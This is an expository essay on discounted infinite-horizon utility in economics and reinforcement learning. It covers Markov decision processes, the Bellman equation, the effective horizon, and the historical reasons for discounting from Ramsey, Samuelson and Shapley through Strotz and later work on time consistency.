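# Discounted infinite-horizon utility as a model of what an agent wants, and its assumptions

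## The model and the assumptions inside it

Discounted infinite-horizon utility is a mathematical model of a goal. It assigns a number, the reward, to every step of an agent's endless future. Each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same small proportion, and the agent prefers the course of action with the largest expected sum of these discounted rewards. Economists apply the model to people who save and firms that replace machinery, and computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who mostly start from behaviour and try to recover the preferences behind it, with engineers, who start from the rewards and look for the behaviour that yields the most reward.

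*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes expected, cumulative, discounted reward as the standard way to get from rewards to preferences. It is standard largely because it is convenient. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) pointed out that the motive for discounting at a constant rate had historically been practical, and that nobody had established that it suits general use, such as modeling human preferences.

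### States, actions, transitions, rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

*Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives a small example of a complete MDP. Sam decides every weekend whether to party or relax. When Sam is healthy, partying gives a reward of 10 and a 0.7 probability of being healthy the next weekend, while relaxing gives a reward of 7 and a 0.95 probability of being healthy. When Sam is sick, partying gives a reward of 2 and a 0.1 probability of recovering by the next weekend, while relaxing gives no reward and a 0.5 probability of recovering.

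A policy is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in each state or, more generally, after each history. An example is "party when healthy, relax when sick". If last month's parties also affected Sam's health, two states would be too few, and the modeller would have to add facts about past parties to the state. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, treats the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

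### The discounted sum and the Bellman equation

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one course of events. With r₀ for the reward at the current step and γ for the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Chance enters through the transitions and perhaps the policy, so the agent compares expected returns. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is

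Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], where s₀ = s and the agent chooses every action according to π.

The discounted sum of rewards is finite if γ is less than 1 and the rewards are bounded. For a reward of 1 at every step, the sum is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so S = 1 + γS, and S = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, the sum is 10. If no reward is larger than M in size, the return lies between −M/(1−γ) and M/(1−γ). The sum can diverge if either condition fails. With γ = 1, a dollar per step and a hundred dollars per step both add up to infinity, so they can't be ranked by their sums. With γ = 0.9 and rewards that double at every step, each term is 1.8 times the one before it, so the sum grows without bound.

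The same trick gives the equation on which nearly all computation in this field rests:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ(rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + …) = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Vπ(s) = E[ rₜ + γGₜ₊₁ | sₜ = s ] = E[ r(s,a) + γVπ(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The first line is algebra, and it works because the weights shrink by the same factor at every step. The second line puts the value of the next state in place of everything that follows, which is legitimate only because the next state holds all that matters about the past. For the best achievable value V*, the agent takes the maximum over actions:

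V*(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′) }, where the sum runs over the next states s′.

The infinite-horizon problem now reduces to one equation per state. In a finite MDP with γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution, V*, and an agent follows an optimal policy if it always takes an action that attains the maximum in the current state's equation. It needs to look only one step ahead because V* already accounts for later rewards. Computing V* can still be infeasible. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts backgammon at about 10²⁰ states and estimates that an exact solution would take the fastest computers of its day thousands of years.

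Sam's problem has only two equations, which can be solved by hand. Let D be the value of being healthy minus the value of being sick. Relaxing while healthy lowers the immediate reward by 3 and raises the chance of health next weekend by 0.25, so it is better than partying only when 0.25γD exceeds 3. Relaxing while sick lowers the immediate reward by 2 and raises that chance by 0.4, so it is better when 0.4γD exceeds 2. Solving for D shows how the best policy changes with γ while the rewards stay the same. Below a γ of about 0.45, Sam should party every weekend. Between about 0.45 and 0.97, Sam should party when healthy and relax when sick. Above about 0.97, Sam should relax every weekend.

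The recurrence originally had no discount factor γ. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied a factory machine whose operator must decide when to inspect it, repair it or let it run. He wrote the best total over N remaining stages as the highest achievable sum of the immediate payoff and the expected best total over the next N−1 stages. He proved that this total grows in proportion to N if every state can lead to every other and payoffs are non-negative and somewhere positive. Under these conditions, the undiscounted total over an endless run is infinite.

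### Steady or invest

The plan "Steady" gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, and the plan "Invest" gives 0 for ten steps and then 2 per step for ever. Steady is worth 1/(1−γ). Invest would be worth 2/(1−γ) if its rewards started immediately, but they start ten steps late, so it is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ).

| γ | Steady | Invest | Steps that carry half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
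| 0.933 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 180.9 | 69 |

The agent prefers a reward of 2 in ten steps to a reward of 1 now if 2γ¹⁰ is more than 1, which is true when γ is above (1/2)^(1/10), about 0.933. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a smaller version of the same problem. One action gives a reward of 1 and then 0, the other gives 0 and then 2, and the agent returns to the choice after each round. The preferred action changes at γ = 0.5, because the larger reward arrives only one step later.

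Without discounting, Invest's total reward equals Steady's after twenty steps and then exceeds it by a margin that grows without limit. An agent with γ = 0.9 can know this and still choose Steady. The arithmetic is the same whether γ represents impatience, a chance that the process stops, or a device to keep the sum finite, but whether the choice is a mistake depends on which of these γ represents.

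### The effective horizon

All the weights 1, γ, γ², … together come to 1/(1−γ), and the first h of them come to (1−γʰ)/(1−γ). The first h steps therefore carry a share 1−γʰ of the total. That share is one half when γʰ = 1/2, which gives

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ),

or about 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95. This is the effective horizon as Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines it. It also explains the flip in the table: doubled pay is worth waiting for as long as the wait is shorter than the time in which the weight halves. At γ = 0.9 that time is 6.6 steps, so the agent who turns down a ten-step wait would accept a six-step one.

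Other conventions are also in use. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) counts the steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight, for any chosen ε. Covering 99 per cent at γ = 0.95 takes 90 steps. Many people use 1/(1−γ), which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon. At γ = 0.95 this gives 20 steps, which cover about 64 per cent of the weight. Two authors may therefore give the same agent horizons of 14 and 20 steps only because they use different conventions.

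Hutter also remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a fair rule of thumb when rewards are of similar size, but rewards beyond that horizon still count. For example, a reward of 170 at a delay of 100 steps outweighs a reward of 1 now.

How quickly a given γ discounts the future depends on the length of a step, which can be any stage of decision making, of any duration. With γ = 0.95, half the weight falls within about two weeks if a step is a day, and within about thirteen and a half years if it is a year. A modeller who halves the length of each step must raise γ from 0.95 to √0.95, about 0.975, to keep the same rate of discounting over time.

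### Rewards, utilities and the four axioms

A reward is a number assigned to one step, while a utility, in decision theory, is a number assigned to a whole future. Utilities represent the agent's preferences, so the agent prefers whichever of two futures has the higher utility. Rust and Rawat (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call r(s,a) "the reward or utility function", as economists commonly do. However, the justification for utilities is much older and stronger than the one for rewards.

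It is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences over lotteries, that is, over outcomes with probabilities attached. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate its four axioms for an agent that compares histories. Applied to Steady, Invest and a third future, "Nothing", which pays 0 for ever, the expected utility axioms come to this:

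- Completeness: of any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. "I can't compare these" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: if Invest is at least as good as Steady, and Steady at least as good as Nothing, then Invest is at least as good as Nothing.
- Independence: an agent that prefers Invest to Steady also prefers a coin flip between Invest and Nothing to a coin flip between Steady and Nothing, and the same holds for any odds and any third outcome, as long as both lotteries share them.
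- Continuity: if Steady ranks between Invest and Nothing, there is some probability of Invest, with Nothing otherwise, that is exactly as good as Steady for sure.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when it behaves as though it assigned a number to each outcome and maximised the expected number. These numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, and the continuity axiom gives a way to measure them. For a discounting agent at γ = 0.95, the break-even probability is 20/23.9, or about 0.84. If Nothing has utility 0 and Invest has utility 1, Steady therefore has utility of about 0.84.

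Bowling and colleagues note that the independence axiom drew scepticism early on, and that other systems omit completeness. Even if one accepts all four axioms, they establish only a utility for each whole future. They don't require that utility to be a sum over steps, discounted by γ. An agent can satisfy them whether it prefers Steady to Invest, Invest to Steady, or Nothing to both.

Such a utility can be turned into rewards in a trivial sense. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. Over any finite history, these rewards add up, undiscounted, to the utility of the history, apart from an arbitrary starting value. But the reward may depend on everything that happened before. If an agent wants to visit Rome exactly once, the first visit raises its utility and the second lowers it, although the two steps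 may look identical. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state, action or observation, requires preferences to satisfy more than the four axioms. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that memoryless preferences give a reward for each transition together with a multiplier on future utility, and that a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

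Shifting the zero point also affects utilities and rewards differently. Adding 5 to the utility of every future changes no preferences. Adding a constant c to every reward in an endless process changes none either, because every value rises by c/(1−γ), but it can change preferences if the process can end. For example, a designer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly can give it a reward of −1 for every step inside. If the designer adds 1 to each of those rewards, the robot has no reason to leave, and if the designer adds 2, it does best to stay.

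### What the formula takes for granted

The expected discounted sum combines seven assumptions about what the agent wants.

1. A single scalar: everything that matters to the agent at a given step fits on one numerical scale, so that enough of one good makes up for the loss of any other.
2. Addition over time: what a reward contributes does not depend on the rewards around it, so an agent cannot value variety, or a life that improves, over and above the rewards themselves.
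3. Markov reward: the reward depends only on the latest state, action or observation, so a second trip to Rome pays as much as the first unless the state records the first.
4. Weights that depend only on delay: two rewards equally far away shrink by the same factor, whatever they are for and whatever state the agent is in when they arrive.
5. One fixed γ: each further step of delay costs the same proportion, whether it is the first step or the thousandth.
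6. Expectation over chance: the agent ranks gambles by their mean return, so a sure return of 10 is exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 20.
7. No last step: the process goes on for ever, and a task that does end counts as one that enters a final state and collects 0 from then on.

The sixth assumption is stronger than the expected utility theorem supports. The axioms support maximising expected utility, but utility could be any increasing function of the return. For example, an agent that maximised the expected square root of its return would satisfy all four axioms and would take the sure 10 over the gamble.

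The assumptions that rewards add up and that they are Markov don't restrict an agent's preferences much unless they are made together. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the construction by Bowling and colleagues turns any utility over finite histories into a sum. If the state may record the whole history, every reward is Markov by definition. The assumptions become restrictive when someone fixes a set of states in advance and requires the rewards to be Markov in those states. For the trip to Rome, adding one yes-or-no entry to the state is enough to satisfy them, but in general the state may need much more. Pitis gives a recipe that merges histories only when they end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences over what to do next, and he notes that the resulting set of states may be uncountable even when the original set was finite.

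## 1928 to 1957: where the discount factor came from and what it can mean

Between 1928 and 1957, economists and mathematicians found several unrelated reasons to shrink future rewards by a constant factor. All of them lead to the same formula, so we cannot tell from the formula alone why an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses Steady over Invest.

### Ramsey's sum without discounting

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed a community that lasts forever, never changes in size or tastes, and adds up its enjoyments at different times. He refused to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, calling discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to a weak imagination.

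This left him with a sum that could be infinite, so he added up losses instead of gains. Bliss, or B, was his name for the highest rate of enjoyment the economy can ever reach or approach. If U is the present rate of enjoyment, the community falls short of Bliss by B − U at each moment. The total shortfall over all time is finite if the community reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough, and the best plan makes that total as small as possible. For Steady and Invest, Bliss is 2 per step. Invest falls short by 2 for ten steps, a total of 20, while Steady falls short by 1 for ever, so Invest is better. The method can't rank a plan that gives 1 for ever against one that gives 1.9 for ever, because both have an infinite shortfall.

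Ramsey credited the economist John Maynard Keynes with a short derivation of the resulting rule for saving. Suppose the nation saves z pounds a year. If it saves one pound less, it reaches every later stage of its growth 1/z of a year late. It loses 1/z of a year of Bliss and gains 1/z of a year at its present level, a net cost of (B − U)/z. At the best rate of saving, this cost equals the extra enjoyment u from spending the pound now. Therefore

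z × u = B − U.

Ramsey tried the rule on a family with £500 a year, using made-up utilities. He set bliss at 8 and the utility of spending £200 at 3, with one more pound at that level adding about 1/60. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5, which is the difference between bliss and the family's utility (8 − 3). He conceded that nobody would normally suggest saving so much.

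In the second part of the paper, Ramsey discounted utility after all, at a constant rate ρ. In his example, an enjoyment loses half its weight with every hundred years of delay, which is about 0.7 per cent a year, or γ = 0.993 for a yearly step. Even a small rate considerably changes how much a community should save. In one special case, the community lives on interest at rate r, and the utility of an extra pound is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power α. It should save a share (r − ρ)/(αr) of its income. With r at 4 per cent and α = 2, that share is a half without discounting, three eighths at ρ = 1 per cent and a quarter at 2 per cent. If ρ exceeds r, the community uses up its capital. Ramsey also considered families that live for ever but have different discount rates. In equilibrium, the patient families enjoy Bliss and the impatient ones live at subsistence level.

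Ramsey thought the discount rate had to be constant if all generations shared the same preferences, as he assumed. If people in 1928 applied a higher rate to the first fifty years than to later years, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the higher rate.

Ramsey may have been less opposed to discounting in his own life. An earlier after-dinner talk of his seems to conflict with the paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper concerned the rate for a whole society. A person can consistently discount their own future and be impartial between generations. Economists and philosophers still dispute whether a society should discount.

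### Samuelson's experiment

The modern form of the discounted formula comes from Paul Samuelson's *A Note on Measurement of Utility* (1937). Fievet's *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (2021) shows that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure how much utility a person gets from income, and that he needed choices over time to do it.

Samuelson imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a fixed period, while the unspent part earns interest at rate r. He assumed that the person maximises

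J = ∫ U(x) e^(−πt) dt,

where x is the rate of spending at time t, U is the utility of spending at that rate, and π is a constant discount rate. At the best plan, moving a pound from one date to another brings no gain. A pound kept until time t grows to e^(rt) pounds, and the utility it buys then has weight e^(−πt). If U′(x) is the utility of an extra pound at spending level x, it follows that

U′(x) e^((r−π)t) is the same at every t.

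An observer who knows r and π can therefore infer U′ from how spending rises or falls, and recover U except for its zero point and unit. Samuelson suggested finding π by looking for the interest rate at which the person's spending stays constant, because r = π there.

The measurement relies on the assumption that the person maximises J, and Samuelson called that assumption "completely arbitrary". He assumed a constant π for simplicity. He also pointed out that the integral makes satisfaction at each instant depend only on consumption at that instant, which rules out habits and anticipation.

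Simpler experiments than his, in which people choose only between single dated rewards, would not even determine the discount rate. Fievet recalls a result by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein (1982) that many pairs of discount rates and utility functions fit the same preferences over dated rewards. Suppose someone is indifferent between a small reward now and a large one in ten steps. This fits utilities of 1 and 2 with γ = 0.933, but it also fits utilities of 1 and 4 with γ = 0.871, because squaring both the utilities and γ leaves the order of all single dated rewards unchanged. Squaring does not preserve the order of sums, however, so choices between whole streams of rewards can determine the discount rate.

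Samuelson did not offer the formula as a guide to what people or governments should do. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* quotes his remark that the idea that such an investigation could influence ethical judgments of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists". But within a few decades many economists treated a constant discount rate as the only rational one, largely because of later results about which agents keep to their plans.

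### A chance of stopping at every step

An agent that doesn't care when its rewards arrive may still have to discount them, because it may not be around to collect them. Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) builds this possibility into games in which two players move between a finite number of positions. In each round, both players choose a move at the same time and one pays the other. The game may then end, with a probability that can depend on the position and the moves but is never zero.

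*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) restates the argument in modern notation. Let s be the smallest stopping probability and M the largest payment. The game survives t rounds with probability at most (1−s)^t, so the expected total is finite even though nobody discounts anything. It is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s. If one player has no real choices, the game becomes a one-player decision problem. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* makes this reduction to a Markov decision process for games that never end.

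With a constant stopping probability the link to discounting is exact. Suppose that after every reward the process ends with probability 1−γ, whatever has happened so far, and let T be the number of rewards the agent receives. The agent receives the reward rₜ only if the process has survived t chances to stop, which has probability γᵗ. Therefore

E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1) ] = Σ P(T > t) E[rₜ] = Σ γᵗ E[rₜ].

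The left side is the expected undiscounted sum over an uncertain lifetime, and the right side is the expected discounted sum over an endless one. Setting every reward to 1 gives the mean lifetime, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The median lifetime is shorter, at about 69 steps, and those first 69 steps also carry about half the discount weight. About 37 per cent of lifetimes last longer than 100 steps.

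The two sums agree only on average. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is always 100. The undiscounted total over an uncertain lifetime also averages 100, but its standard deviation is about 99.5. A risk-averse agent would not treat the two as equivalent.

### When survival depends on the agent

The derivation assumes that the probability of ending at each step, called the hazard, is constant, known and beyond the agent's control. Few real hazards meet these conditions. Machines wear out and people age, so their hazards rise. An agent that is unsure of its hazard rate should not discount at a constant rate.

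The condition that the agent cannot influence the hazard matters most for its decisions. Suppose an operator can run a machine hard for a reward of 2 per step or gently for 1.5, and the machine breaks for good with probability 0.02 per step if run hard and 0.01 if run gently. A modeller who sets γ to 0.99 for both calculates that running hard is worth 2/0.01 = 200 and running gently 150. The correct values are 2/0.02 = 100 for running hard and 1.5/0.01 = 150 for running gently. Using one γ for both ignores the extra breakdowns that hard running causes, so the modeller chooses the wrong policy.

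The remedy is to put the hazard into the transitions by adding a final state, "broken", with a value of 0, and giving each action its own probability of leading there. Shapley's games already had this form. A constant γ is the special case in which every action in every state has the same probability of ending the process.

A γ below 1 can represent a disaster only if the disaster ends everything. Ramsey assumed that no disaster would sweep away the nation's savings, and he considered wars and earthquakes the most serious omission from his theory. He warned that a very low interest rate could not account for them, because they destroy the capital as well as the interest. If an earthquake destroys half a community's capital, the community continues with less, so a model needs to represent the loss as a transition to a poorer state.

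Mortality also explains little of the impatience that researchers measure. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals. If mortality were the only reason to discount, a γ of 0.9 per year would imply a mean remaining life of ten years, far less than most adults have left.

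### Interest and growth

In Bellman's 1957 example, an operator deciding when to repair a factory machine maximised an undiscounted total. A firm that replaces equipment over decades can take its discount factor from the interest rate. If it can borrow and lend at a rate r, a pound now and 1+r pounds next year are interchangeable, so γ = 1/(1+r). Suppose a machine costs £1,000 and saves £150 at the end of each of the next ten years. It is worth buying at 5 per cent interest, because the savings have a present value of £1,158, but not at 10 per cent, which reduces that value to £922. Ronald Howard's book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) applied Bellman's approach to car replacement and covered both discounted rewards and the long-run average.

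Ramsey distinguished the interest rate from the discount rate for utility. Anyone who can borrow and lend at rate r must value a pound now and 1+r pounds next year equally, however patient they are, because they can exchange one for the other.

Steady and Invest show how much the two can differ. Suppose the rewards are in pounds and the interest rate is 11.1 per cent per step, which gives γ = 0.9. Even a perfectly patient owner should take Steady. By lending out the first ten payments, the owner can combine the savings with the later payments to get about £2.87 per step for ever from step ten onwards, compared with only £2 from Invest. We therefore can't infer anything about the owner's patience from the choice of Steady. We could if the rewards were days of good health, which the owner cannot lend.

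Biologists discount for a similar reason. In a growing population, an offspring born later makes up a smaller share of the total. In the theory of how organisms divide their lives between growth and reproduction, the discount rate is the population's growth rate plus the mortality rate. Tannira and Bettencourt accordingly distinguish three origins of discounting: impatience, the risk of not collecting the reward, and a standard of comparison that changes over time.

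### Discounting as an aid to computation

A designer may also choose γ because it makes the problem easier to solve. The usual method starts with any guess V at the values of the states and improves it by applying the right side of the Bellman equation:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) }.

Take two guesses, V and W, that differ by at most d in any state. For a given action the immediate reward is the same under both, and the averages of V and W over the next states differ by at most d. The value of the action therefore differs by at most γd. If the value of every action differs by at most γd, the largest value does too. Hence

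maxₛ |(TV)(s) − (TW)(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |V(s) − W(s)|.

Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. Repeated updates converge to the solution from any starting guess, because each one multiplies the distance to it by at most γ. The solution is unique, because two solutions a distance d apart would stay d apart after an update, but the update must bring them within γd of each other, so d must be 0. For a reward of 1 per step at γ = 0.9, the updates starting from 0 give 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and approach 10. With γ = 1, they give 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit.

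Shapley's proof, as Kalogiannis presents it, has the same structure, with the smallest stopping probability s in place of 1−γ and the value of a two-player game in place of the maximum over actions. The method does not require the players to have a time preference.

A lower γ speeds up the calculation. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 updates at γ = 0.9, 688 at γ = 0.99 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999. These figures apply when the transition probabilities are known. Rawat notes that the guaranteed rate of convergence is slower than geometric for reinforcement learning, which has to estimate values from sampled steps.

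A lower γ can also reduce the damage from poor estimates. Suppose an agent whose true γ is 0.99 can take a reward of 5 and stop, or enter a loop that gives a reward of 0.02 per step forever. The loop is worth 2, so the agent should stop. If it has little data and estimates the loop's reward at 0.12 per step, it values the loop at 12 and enters. If it plans with γ = 0.9 instead, it values the loop at 1.2 and correctly stops. But if the loop's reward really is 0.12, the agent should enter, and planning with γ = 0.9 makes it stop. Lowering γ reduces the effect of estimation errors but biases the agent against distant rewards, so it helps only when the errors are the larger problem.

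Machine learning researchers have studied this trade-off. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) write that discounting generally reduces approximation errors and the variance from distant rewards, citing Petrik and Scherrer (2008) and Amit and colleagues (2020). Jiang and colleagues (2015) examined the trade-off for an agent that plans with a model estimated from limited data.

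Discounting is still used for computational reasons. Moghimi and colleagues write that it can represent time preference and unknown termination times and make learning more stable, and that designers typically treat γ as a fixed part of the problem or as a setting to tune. They also note that as γ approaches 1, the variance of the learning updates grows sharply, and training becomes unstable and slow.

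The contraction argument also explains why designers seldom use other discount functions over an infinite horizon. Under hyperbolic discounting with weights 1/(1+t), the factor for one more step of delay is 1/2 at the first step and 10/11 at the tenth, and it keeps rising towards 1, so no single factor below 1 bounds all the updates. Moghimi and colleagues avoid this problem by following the general discount function up to a planning horizon and using a constant γ after it.

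### What an observer can infer from γ

Suppose an observer sees an agent choose Steady over Invest and correctly works out that it acts on γ = 0.9. If the agent is impatient, the observer has learned that it wants a smaller total sooner rather than a larger total later. Making the agent's life safer would not change its choice. The observer still can't conclude that the choice is good for the agent, or that a government should discount on its behalf.

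If γ is a survival probability, the agent wants as large a total as it can get before the process ends, and it has no preference for early rewards as such. It would switch to Invest if the hazard fell from 10 per cent to below about 6.7 per cent per step. It would also give up some reward to reduce the hazard if it could, because at a reward of 1 per step, halving the hazard would raise its expected total from 10 to 20. An impatient agent that faces no hazard would give up nothing for the same protection, so an observer who can offer this trade can tell the two agents apart.

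When γ comes from an interest rate, it describes the market, so an observer has to infer the agent's patience from how it spends its money. If the agent's utility function doesn't change over time, its spending rises over time when its discount rate for utility is below the interest rate, and falls when that rate is above it.

If a designer chose γ to make learning stable, its value is no evidence about the designer's goal. The designer may well want the program to choose Invest and regard its choice of Steady as a defect. The trained program will still act on the short horizon, so γ remains useful for predicting its behaviour.

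Several of these reasons can apply to one agent, and their factors multiply. In choices that don't affect its survival, an agent with a time preference of 0.95 per step and a survival probability of 0.947 behaves like one that has γ = 0.9 and is certain to survive. An observer can infer only the product from those choices. To separate the factors, the observer has to change the survival probability and see whether the choices change.

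## 1955 to 2011: which discount functions let an agent keep to its plan

An agent that replans every morning applies its discount weights to delays counted from that morning. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when such an agent will still choose the plan it made earlier if it has learned nothing unexpected in the meantime. He found that in general it will not.

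A person with hyperbolic weights might multiply the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1+0.2t). Offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow, this person compares 100 with 110/1.2 = 91.7 and takes the 100. Offered 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days, the same person compares 100/7 = 14.3 with 110/7.2 = 15.3 and plans to wait for the 110. The plan holds for 25 days, until the smaller reward is five days away and both options are worth exactly 50. After that, the person prefers the 100, even though only the time left until the rewards has changed.

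A geometric discounter always makes the same choice, whether that choice is a day or a year away. It waits for the 110 if γ is above 100/110, about 0.909 per day, and takes the 100 if γ is below that.

### Strotz's condition

Strotz imagined someone who has a fixed stock to consume over a period and gives enjoyment at delay t the weight λ(t). As in Samuelson's experiment, but without interest, the best plan makes the weight times the utility of an extra unit the same at every date. When the person replans at a later date τ, the weight on date t becomes λ(t−τ). The old plan is still best only if the new weight times the utility of an extra unit is also the same at every remaining date. Both conditions can hold only if λ(t−τ) is the same multiple of λ(t) for every remaining date t.

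In 1956, the weight on 1958 relative to 1957 is λ(2)/λ(1). In 1957, it is λ(1)/λ(0). The person will choose the same division of consumption between the two years both times only if these ratios are equal. The same argument applies to later years, so each weight must be the same fraction γ of the one before, which gives λ(t) = γᵗ.

Suppose someone has 110 units to spend over three days and has logarithmic utility, so the best plan divides spending in proportion to each day's weight. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is to spend 60, 30 and 20. On the second day 50 units remain, the weights for the remaining days are 1 and 1/2, and the person now wants to spend 33.3 and 16.7. With geometric weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the plan is 62.9, 31.4 and 15.7, and replanning on the second day gives 31.4 and 15.7 again.

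Strotz showed that this condition applies even if enjoyment at each moment depends in any way on past or future consumption, so it covers habits and anticipation. The condition also sets no limit on patience. A person who doesn't discount at all keeps to plans as reliably as one who halves the weight every day, because weights that never fall have a constant ratio of 1.

The condition does need the weights to depend on delay. Strotz contrasted such weights with those attached to a calendar date. Someone whose birthday is 26 September may value a glass of champagne that day far more than one a week later, but this extra value doesn't change as the day comes closer, so it gives them no reason to revise the plan.

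### Weights tied to dates

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the weights depend on both the date of the reward and the age of the agent. At each time k the agent has a list of weights, or discount vector, in which dᵏₜ is the weight on a reward at time t. Their theorem covers every possible environment. The agent is time-consistent exactly when each later vector is a rescaling of the first:

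dᵏₜ = αₖ d¹ₜ for every t from k onwards, where αₖ is a positive number that may differ from one k to the next.

Rescaling is clearly enough. It multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so the best plan stays best.

Rescaling is the only change to the weights that lets the agent keep to its plan. Suppose the agent can choose between rewards at two future dates, sized so that it is exactly indifferent at time 1. If it strictly preferred the first reward at time k, a tiny increase in the second would make it choose the second at time 1 but still choose the first at time k, breaking the plan. So the agent must also be indifferent at time k, which means that the ratio of the two weights hasn't changed. The same argument works for every pair of dates, and if all the ratios stay the same, the weights have only been rescaled.

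If weights depend only on delay, the second vector is the first shifted by one place. If the two are also multiples of each other, each weight is a constant multiple of the one before it, so the weights are geometric, which is Strotz's result.

Without that extra assumption, the weights can have any shape. Suppose a designer builds an agent on day 0 and permanently attaches the weight 1/(1+0.2t) to day t. On day 30 the agent still uses 1/7 for day 30 and 1/7.2 for day 31, so 110 tomorrow is worth 110 × 7/7.2 = 106.9 today. That is more than the 100 it could take now, so it waits as planned. This is the same curve that made the person in the first example change course. The agent does choose differently at different ages, because on day 0 it would have taken 100 at once over 110 the next day. A fixed lifetime, with a weight of 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards, is also consistent because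 its weights are permanently attached to dates. The shape of the dated weights determines how the agent's horizon changes with age.

### An agent that postpones for ever

An agent that keeps changing its plan can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to the current step and the next one and none to anything later. It can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step it sees that waiting one step will bring 2/3 instead of 1/2, so it waits, intending to collect at the second. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It does the same at every later step, so it never collects and earns nothing.

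A geometric discounter eventually takes the reward. At step n it compares n/(n+1) now with γ(n+1)/(n+2) for waiting one more step, so it waits only while γ exceeds 1 − 1/(n+1)². With γ = 0.9, the agent waits at the first two steps and takes 3/4 at the third, as it planned at the start.

Some real programs resemble the agent that looks two steps ahead. Programs that play board games often search a fixed number of moves ahead, and this horizon slides forward with every move. Lattimore and Hutter observe that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble, and they suppose this is because few strategic games reward postponement the way their example does.

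Small inconsistencies in an agent's discounting do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter define the loss as the value of the agent's best plan minus the value of what it actually does, both measured with its initial weights. For rewards between 0 and 1, this loss is at most the sum of all the step-by-step changes in the weights, plus the total difference between the first weight vector and the last one that matters, plus an arbitrarily small remainder for the distant future. If the weights change by a total of 0.001 at each of ten steps, the loss is at most about 0.02. Rounding errors in γ therefore do little harm, and neither does cutting off a geometric sum at a sufficiently distant horizon. The bound does not guarantee a small loss for the agent that looks two steps ahead, because that agent raises the weight of one future reward from 0 to 1 at every step.

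### Mixtures and unknown hazards

An average of geometric discount functions with different discount factors is not geometric. For example, the average of the functions with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 starts at 1 and falls to 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43 after one, two and three steps. The ratio of each value to the one before is 0.70, then 0.76, then 0.81, but it would be constant for a geometric function. The ratio keeps rising towards 0.9 because the γ = 0.5 part shrinks faster, so almost all the remaining weight soon comes from the γ = 0.9 part. Any such mixture behaves this way, including one that comes from adding up several objectives with different discount factors.

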